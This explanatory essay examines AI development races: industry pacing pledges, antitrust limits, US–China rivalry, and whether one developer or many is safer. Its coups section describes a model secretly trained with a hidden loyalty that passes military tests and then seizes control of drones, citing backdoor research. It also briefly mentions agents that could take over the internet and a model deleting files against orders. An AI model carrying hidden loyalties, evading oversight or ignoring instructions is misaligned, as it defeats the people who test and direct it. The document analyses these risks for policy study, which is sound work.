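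The companies were only months apart, so these pauses are evidence against the idea that competitors can never risk stopping. But the pauses were short, and each company had a selfish reason to pause, because a second incident could have brought lawsuits and strict regulation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought the companies had not yet used the extra time to set up serious preventive controls.

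### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The other was the incident at Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling capable ones. He thought researchers could now learn a great deal from the models they had, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

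His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
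3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest, and a general slowdown or pause the hardest, according to Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the heads of competing companies supported Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, within nine hours of his call for the industry to slow down. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to pace their work on the most advanced AI, and said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk later added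 that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would limit its misuse, but companies could still race by using unreleased models to build better ones.

Developers have said they would welcome a slowdown that binds them all, as we would expect if they race mainly because they fear one another. But saying so committed them to little, and they had other reasons to say it. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about AI, elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

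President Trump and the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, both treated a proposal to slow AI development as a threat to their country's position. Trump rejected it, repeating that whoever wins AI wins. The Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Other critics thought the leading companies wanted to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said the call was otherwise a bid for "regulatory capture". Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the rules for everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained in November about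 rules that only companies with large legal teams could satisfy, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A rule can both make AI safer and protect established companies, so the critics' suspicion does not refute the case for pacing. There is less reason for suspicion about outside evaluators, who would burden only the leading companies. Letting those companies agree among themselves how fast to develop AI would be easier to abuse.

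### Antitrust law

The second step of Amodei's plan conflicts with antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn one whose only purpose is to restrict output, whatever reasons the companies give. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as that kind of agreement. The firm thinks a court would view companies more favorably if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable. Such an arrangement would leave out the part of the plan meant to end the race.

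Amodei suggested that the government mediate between the companies or waive the antitrust rules. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for an exemption. On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives executives a reason to avoid discussing restraint, even in public. Rivals in a trust dilemma need to assure one another that they will hold back, so antitrust law could help keep them racing even if they would all rather slow down.

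Admitting outside evaluators avoids this problem, because each company can do it alone. That may be one reason companies acted on this part of the plan first.

### What the companies did next

On September 29, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole process. These promises concern checks on AI development rather than its speed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, and that nobody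 can enforce the accord. At the same event, Trump said that the contest with China would have a winner and a loser.

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators in October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have access like an employee's, and the company can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). All four work within agreed limits, and OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

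On the day Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI had promised to follow Anthropic, so this is a clear case of a practice spreading between rivals, and it spread much faster than most regulation does. But competition also limited how much access evaluators got. According to thezvi, neither company gave them the full access Amodei had described, because both have trade secrets to protect. That secrecy makes the evaluators less useful for reassuring competitors.

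Progress did not visibly slow across the industry. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI resumed work on Astra, and by November the research group Epoch AI had tested a version of it, GPT-6.2 Astra, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Google's releases show that supporting pacing did not stop a company from launching new models. However, Google may have planned them long before September, and they do not prove that it developed the models faster than it would have without the call for pacing.

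Anthropic went further, announcing on November 30 that it had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company had moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

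Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei asked Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds two weeks absurdly short. He supposes that once AI can improve itself, it might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while the waits Amodei recommends would add 360 to 540 days.

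The gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days it believes is right for the industry gives some idea of how much competition affects its decision. Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait alone. It describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that it may extend, so caution about an untested rule could explain part of the gap. Most of the gap is probably due to the disadvantage of waiting while Google and OpenAI do not.

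Investors do not seem to have been the main obstacle to Anthropic going slower. Its shares were about 8% higher in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one day's price has many causes and a six-week delay is short.

Anthropic's commitments about competitors may soon matter. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without help from AI, and a doubling is one of the company's tests for a "highly capable" model. But Anthropic clarified in July that a doubling counts only if overall progress is accelerating, not if it is steady or slowing. This definition is defensible, and there is no sign that competition prompted it, but it leaves the company considerable discretion over when its strictest rules begin.

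### Fear of the other country

American opponents of regulation often argue that slowing down would let China catch up. Sacks and other influential technology figures made this case on the day Amodei's essay came out. The Trump administration has long favored light regulation, partly so that American AI will surpass China's. But it also expects light regulation to encourage innovation, so it might resist strict rules even without a Chinese rival. Fear of China has made federal regulation harder, but California and New York still passed laws on frontier AI.

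Amodei accepts part of the argument. He thinks the United States and its allies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that do not slow down will overtake them. If the lead is six to twelve months and Chinese developers keep their pace, a six-week delay by every American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. That allows some caution, but not repeated delays unless China slows down too.

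The American lead over China in AI may be larger than the gap between current models suggests, because China is short of computing power. One of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). Comparing two sites does not measure either country's total capacity, and Chinese companies have also used advanced chips in data centres abroad.

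The American government has tried to widen the gap between American and Chinese developers. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that sell significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

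Amodei supports limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The limits slow a rival rather than American companies, and rivalry explains them better than ambition or error does. They would make a race less dangerous only if American companies used a longer lead to be more careful, which the rules don't require. Stafford and colleagues' model also suggests that a hostile rival who is only slightly behind may take greater risks to catch up.

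Rivalry has not prevented all cooperation. In September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline lets each side warn the other about an accident without giving up any advantage, so it is among the easiest agreements for competitors to reach.

Wider agreements have been weak. On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a company that slowed down because of it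 could not be sure that some of its strongest competitors would do the same.

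## Would fewer developers, or only one, be safer?

Companies and governments can stay outside an agreement like the Paris Call, so AI might be safer if fewer of them were building it. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports this, because fewer firms with the same total resources spend more of those resources on safety. A single developer would have nobody to race. But several rivals may catch mistakes that one developer would miss, and can stop any one of them from dominating the rest.

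### What rivals can do for safety

Customers can punish an unreliable AI system only if they have another to switch to, so a monopolist's customers would mostly have to put up with it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, lists customers among the forces behind a race to the top, if they want safer systems and can tell which ones are safer. Customers mostly notice everyday failures, but these are sometimes signs of larger dangers, because a model that deletes files after being told not to may also ignore more important orders.

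Insurers could add to the pressure by comparing the records of several developers and charging the careless ones more. But insurers base their prices on past claims, so insurance, like customers' choices, works best against frequent, moderate harms.

Competitors also have a reason to look for faults in each other's models, and the skill to find them. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. A monopolist could hire outside critics, but it would also decide what they saw. Rivalry also limits this checking, because companies keep their newest models and methods secret from one another.

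If developers use different methods, a flaw in one may not affect the others. If each of five methods has a 5% chance of producing an AI that its developer cannot control, and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Having several developers helps only if the systems that work can contain any that don't. Developers also differ less than this example assumes. They build their models in similar ways, train them on much of the same text and hire one another's staff, so a flaw in the common approach could affect them all.

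Finally, a close rival can prevent the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. But a rival six months behind gives less protection when progress is faster. If AI capability doubles every six months, the leader's systems are twice as capable as the rival's. If AI speeds up research so much that capability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable.

Close rivals also make accidents more likely. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the closer the runner-up is, the fewer precautions the leader can take without falling behind. A narrow lead therefore protects the world from domination by one developer but makes development more reckless. Much of the disagreement about the right number of developers comes from different views about which danger is greater.

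### How a small group could seize power

People who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of all these people.

They describe three ways it could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. An executive or engineer could train AI that appears to serve everybody but is secretly loyal to him. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, while nobody else had anything comparable to defend themselves with.

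The secret version might begin years before the coup. The head of an AI company trains a hidden loyalty into a model that the company uses to build its next models, which inherit the loyalty. The army tests a later model, finds nothing wrong and lets it control drones. On a chosen day, the drones stop taking the army's orders. No one has attempted anything like this, but *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some experimental support for one step. Anthropic researchers planted hidden behaviors in language models, and some survived later safety training.

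A single project would make such a plot easier, according to Forethought. It would have no competitor with similar systems, and no commercial reason to sell its best ones to outsiders. It would probably also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, because they would have to share the president's attention. Fewer independent experts would be in a position to expose a hidden loyalty. If each outside group with access to a model had a 30% chance of finding one (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of four independent groups would find it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

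Power might also become concentrated without anyone plotting it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but extreme scenario, which he calls a tail risk. Governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies buy up much of the economy, from energy to logistics, and become part of the security state. They can then punish a country or a firm by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool for preventing this.

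But Carvalho also describes a danger that competition between developers would not remove. Elites have put up with democracy and paid for public education partly because they needed the public as workers and soldiers. If machines take over that work, elites will need the public less, however many companies make the machines. Carvalho notes that only the concentration of the economy depends on how well the leading companies can keep competitors out.

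### Merging the Western developers

One proposal is to merge the leading American companies, perhaps with those of allied countries, into a single project to build AGI. The merged project would have no domestic rival, although teams inside it might still compete. The benefit could be large, since a common pace removes most of the danger in Gan's model. But the laboratories in that model remain separate, so a government that could enforce a common pace would not need to merge them. Forethought considers this kind of regulation fairly feasible, but acknowledges that good regulation is hard in such a young field.

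Merging the Western developers could either lengthen or shorten their lead over China. Pooling all their computing power would speed up the merged project, and a longer lead would let it slow down later, when its systems became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own developers or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to order a pause. A large government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies, though people who fear accidents more than China may count the bureaucracy as an advantage, since it would leave more time for safety research.

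The security argument for a single project is that it would have fewer systems to defend and could get the best protection a government has. But it would also be a more valuable target, so the most capable hackers might attack it sooner and try harder. If it grew big enough, its many staff and buildings might make it no easier to guard than several smaller companies. Instead of merging developers, a government could provide strong security to all of them, or require it. Forethought expects a merger to do more to keep models away from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has some of the best hackers and would have more reason than anyone to attack the project.

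Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad, because it would concentrate power and they have seen no convincing plan to prevent abuse. A single project could promise to sell its services widely and submit to oversight, but could break those promises once it was powerful enough. Competing companies have to sell their services widely to survive.

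Their guess depends on how dangerous they think AI is. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger would cut this risk by a fifth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 8%, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of doom is 10%, the merger lowers it by two percentage points but raises the chance of dictatorship by five, so the merger is a mistake. If the chance of doom is 50%, the merger lowers it by ten points, which outweighs the added risk of dictatorship. Two people who agree on these effects could therefore disagree about whether to merge because they estimate the chance of doom differently.

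### The chance that somebody is reckless

The calculation behind the unilateralist's curse also works for recklessness. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of being reckless, the chance that at least one of them is reckless is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of five developers independently has a 5% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But developers share methods and staff, so if one is reckless, the others are probably more likely to be reckless too, which lowers the figure. If all five shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be about 14%.

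The formula also treats p, each developer's chance of being reckless, as fixed, but competition may raise it. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players took more risks after their opponent had done so. If competition raised p from 5% to 8%, the chance that at least one of five developers was reckless would rise to 34%.

One reckless developer causes a catastrophe only if nobody stops it. The others might find the flaw in time, warn the government or use their own AI to contain the dangerous system. A single reckless developer would have no peers to do this. If a lone developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the table shows how often the careful developers would have to contain the reckless ones for a larger group to be equally safe:

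| Developers | Chance that at least one is reckless | Containment needed to match a single developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 23% | 78% |
| 10 | 40% | 88% |

Whether developers could reach such rates depends on the kind of disaster. Five careful companies could probably contain a rogue system no more capable than their own, but they could do much less about a virus that somebody had already designed and released with the help of a careless developer's model.

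The formula comes from *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). They assume that everybody wants the common good and that each person makes an honest mistake about whether an action is harmful. In one of their examples, the action is harmful enough that someone must overestimate its value by at least one standard deviation to think it worthwhile. One person would do so about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two in 1859.

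Careful people can correct for this. If you are the only one of several well-informed people who thinks an action is safe, the others' reluctance is evidence that you are wrong. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much extra caution works best when everyone in a group uses the same threshold. If the true values of possible actions are spread around zero, a person who is the only one deciding should act whenever their estimate of the value is positive. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the danger grows with the number of people only if they fail to correct for it.

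This is less reassuring for AI than for scientists deciding whether to publish. The correction works for people who want what is best for everyone, but a company that expects to profit from going first has no selfish reason to make it. Another essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends acting without permission and notes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. But a permanent loss of control, unlike most past mistakes, could not be put right.

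The same problem affects agreements, because a single developer can also block a beneficial one. If a pause needs all five developers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the pause has a 23% chance of failing. Fewer developers would make such an agreement easier to reach.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A merger of Western companies would not bind developers elsewhere. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers what kind of authority could. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

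Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium that is difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have made a bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. The method could not have stayed secret for long, because any bright physics student could have rediscovered it. Eventually a few people would have used it, and cities would have become uninhabitable.

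Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, no global authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. Such devastation need not be an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity would survive.

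A black ball could cause damage in several ways. It might let any individual kill millions, as AI could if it helped anyone design a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It might give states an incentive to attack first. It might reward millions of people for doing small harms that add up to a disaster. Or it might have a hidden danger that its inventors discover too late, which is close to what people fear from AI that escapes human control.

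The number of developers matters most for hidden dangers. Each more capable AI system is another chance of running into one, and more developers probably means more such systems. A single careful developer could stop when it saw a warning sign, but Bostrom observes that this would help only if less careful developers did not rush in afterwards. If better methods make powerful AI cheap to build, merging developers would delay that rush but not prevent it.

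Bostrom argues that preventive policing and a global authority would together protect the world against most black balls. The policing would have to be so effective that almost nobody could carry out a destructive act, and the authority would have to be able to compel every state to cooperate. For the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor around the clock. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

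He does not recommend building such a system. He says that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, and that the more probable it is, the more reason there is to strengthen global government. He leaves the arguments against world government almost entirely to others, but warns that such a government would create a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology captured it, people might never be able to try an alternative.

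### Tyranny and decay under a world government

A world government might also arise without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become one. The project's leaders would decide whom its AI obeyed. If the AI then improved itself fast enough, they could quickly automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival system. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. No higher government could take over a national project, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. The proposal to merge Western developers would therefore remove one of the checks on the winner if the merger created a national project.

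In extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" (Econlib, 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how long a world tyranny might last. He notes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died.

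Caplan argues that such regimes last only if each leader's successor is as committed as he was. A regime with foreign rivals has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world or fall dangerously far behind, but what they learn weakens their faith in the system. A world government would not face this problem. He therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political danger, and anything that makes succession easier as the great technological danger.

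AI could make succession much easier for a dictator. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that AI systems need not age or die, that people could copy them, and that it may be possible to reset them if their goals drift. The paper presents these abilities as a way for humanity to preserve values it has chosen, but they would work equally well for a dictator. He could leave the enforcement of his rules to such systems and would need no human heir. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes fixed for a very long time.

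Caplan himself gave only a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, as he recalled on Econlib (2008). Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5% for this century. He admits the figure involves guesswork, and he gave it long before AI could do most of the work of governing. He also thinks unifying the world against global threats could be more dangerous than the threats themselves, because few problems that people once called intolerable turned out to be so.

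One reply is that a tyrant would face many obstacles. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. These obstacles are serious for a human dictatorship but weaker for a government whose AI is far more capable than anyone else's, which is the case that matters here.

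A world government could fail without becoming a tyranny. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks why some systems improve with age while others decay. Large computer programs become so tangled that their owners eventually replace them. Legal codes grow more complicated and harder to change, older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. But life on Earth and industries with many firms tend to keep innovating, even though individual organisms die and firms decline. Hanson worries that a world government would be more like a single firm than an industry.

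When a company decays, it does little harm because customers move to another, but a decaying world government could damage everything at once, and there would be no better-governed country to copy or flee to. The legal scholar Ilya Somin similarly argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* that people could not escape a bad world government by moving to another country.

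Hanson's examples are analogies, and they do not show that a world government would decay faster than national ones. He mostly asks questions, including whether a simple system made of separate parts could avoid decay. A world government that only prevented dangerous AI projects would leave most rivalry between countries and companies untouched, so its decay would do less damage. Justinian's simplification of Roman law also shows that rulers can sometimes repair a decaying system from within.

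Caplan's fear and Hanson's partly conflict, because a government that decays badly enough may not last a thousand years. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson later identified a more worrying possibility, a world government that works well but has bad values. A capable AI bureaucracy would make that combination more likely, because it could stay efficient without competition.

### Between one developer and many

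Governments could keep several developers and still control how many there are and what they may do. Forethought argues that whether there is one project or several matters less than whether it is a good or bad version of that arrangement.

Licensing only a few firms would reduce both the number of developers and the chance that each is reckless. If each of twenty developers has a 5% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 64%. With four developers, it is 19%. If inspections also cut each firm's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one is reckless falls to 8%, and each firm still has three rivals that could expose it. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines. The scheme would fail if the firms captured their regulator, and critics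 already accuse the leading companies of wanting rules that keep newcomers out. It would also not bind developers in other countries.

Shared standards would leave every developer in the market, so they protect best against concentrated power. For example, developers might need a central body's approval to train any AI much more capable than existing systems. That would stop them from gaining an advantage by skipping precautions, the main problem in models of racing. But if all the developers relied on the same test, they would all miss any danger it missed. Regulators could reduce this risk by setting a required level of safety and letting developers reach it in different ways.

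Governments could also limit how far the leader gets ahead. Forethought suggests requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell competitors the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of systems trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. This would make a decisive advantage harder to get, but closer rivals have more reason to cut corners, and the weights could be stolen from any company that buys them.

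A compromise would give a single project only the dangerous part of the work, which is training and testing the most capable models. The project would then let many companies adapt the models and sell them to the public, so customers would still have a choice of products. However, every product would inherit any flaw in the underlying model, and the project's leaders would see the newest systems before anyone else.

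The most detailed proposal for a joint project is Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that ran early communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. Other countries, including China, could join later, and those that stayed out but behaved well would receive a share of the profits.

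The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone and block major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what rules the AI must follow. To pass a major decision, it would need the support of other countries with nearly 15% of the votes, and the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders. The model's weights would be encrypted and split among the founders, so no single government could easily take them.

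Every founder's leaders would also have switches that could shut down the data centres. This guards against a coup by one member but makes mistaken shutdowns more likely. If each of the nine founders independently had a 5% chance of pressing the switch by mistake in a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be 37%. That risk may be acceptable, because a mistaken shutdown is much less harmful than a mistaken launch.

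Forethought gives reasons for starting with democracies only. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people gives a hundred million times as many people a say, while extending the coalition to the whole world multiplies that number by less than a hundred. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents thought a strong leader or the military could govern their country well, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part. But excluding China's government from control of the project gives it a strong reason to race, steal the weights or attack. To reduce this danger, the plan is to offer outsiders money and guarantees of their sovereignty, but they might not believe these promises once the project had superintelligence.

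The person who proposed the Intelsat plan has since become more hesitant about it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to work out how to align AI with human intentions. If he is right, a monopoly would prevent fewer disasters, but its legal ban on rivals would still leave the most powerful AI under one authority.

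## Does faster development add to the total risk?

Competing developers cannot take their time the way a single project with a legal ban on rivals could, and in most models of racing they reach AGI sooner. Faster development alone does not necessarily make a catastrophe more likely, because some dangers grow with each year of delay.

### State risk and transition risk

State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. While countries keep nuclear weapons on alert, each year brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology and doesn't depend on how long the world then lives with it. If the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, the disaster may be the same whether its developers took five years to build it or fifteen.

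Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world faces a 1% risk of catastrophe every year until a new technology makes it safe. If that takes 20 years, the total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If it takes ten years, the total is about 10%. Suppose the transition to the technology adds its own risk. In one case, this risk is 5% at either speed. In another, haste raises it to 20% on the faster path, while it stays at 5% on the slower one.

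| Path | State risk only | With a 5% transition risk | If haste raises the transition risk to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| 10 years | 10% | 14% | 28% |

The faster path is safer until haste pushes its transition risk above about 14%.

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also wrote *Situational Awareness*, develop this argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stopping is not safe if a risky technology already exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, give the mathematics. Let h(A) be the yearly hazard at technology level A, and s(A) the speed at which technology passes through that level. A small step dA takes a time of dA/s(A), so the hazard accumulated along the whole path is

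X = ∫ h(A)/s(A) dA,

and the chance of survival is e^(−X). Doubling the speed at every level halves X. This holds even while technology is becoming more dangerous, because the world has to pass through the dangerous levels anyway.

In this model, permanent stagnation makes eventual catastrophe certain. At a constant hazard of 1% a year, the total risk reaches 63% after a century and keeps rising towards 100%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. However, faster development helps only if the yearly hazard eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any finite speed they consider.

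Transition risk changes the result. Suppose the hazard also depends on speed and equals k(A) × s^z, where z measures how strongly haste raises it. The accumulated hazard is then

X = ∫ k(A) × s^(z − 1) dA.

If z is 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and doubling the speed of development doesn't change the accumulated hazard. If z is 2, doubling the speed doubles that hazard. Developers push z above 1 when they save time by skipping precautions.

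The argument for speed also assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard at time t is the technology level multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², a factor that reflects safety improving over time regardless of technology. If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the accumulated hazard is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the accumulated hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. AI could resemble this case if capabilities sped up while laws and safety research kept their usual pace.

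### Why a richer society might choose safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting the hazard to fall is that safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. In their model, a planner can give up consumption to reduce the hazard. Once it is worth giving up any, the planner chooses a hazard h at which

C^(1 − γ) = β × h × V.

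Here C is consumption, V is the value the planner places on humanity's future, β is how strongly the hazard responds to sacrifice, and γ is how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable. The left side is the benefit of consuming proportionally more, and the right side is the harm from the added danger. With γ = 1.5, quadrupling consumption halves the left side. Since V does not fall, the planner must then at least halve the hazard.

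The hazard therefore rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a curve that economists proposed for pollution. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner, and the prospect of a richer future also gives the planner a reason to be more careful now. But humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1, because otherwise the hazard falls too slowly or not at all.

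In one illustrative simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, peaks in about 25 years, and leaves a 65% chance of surviving for good. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Skipping a decade at such a low hazard avoids little risk, so a small increase in transition risk would cancel the gain. For example, the leap would do more harm than good if it raised transition risk from 5% to more than about 6%.

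Good policy can also make faster development safer when the risk comes from transitions, because a planner who sees the danger spends more on precautions. Once the planner has begun making sacrifices for safety, with β = 2 and γ = 1.5, a brief acceleration lowers the accumulated risk as long as z is below 5, instead of below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because in it, one precaution can protect against several experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses does work that way, but safety equipment has to be bought for each laboratory.

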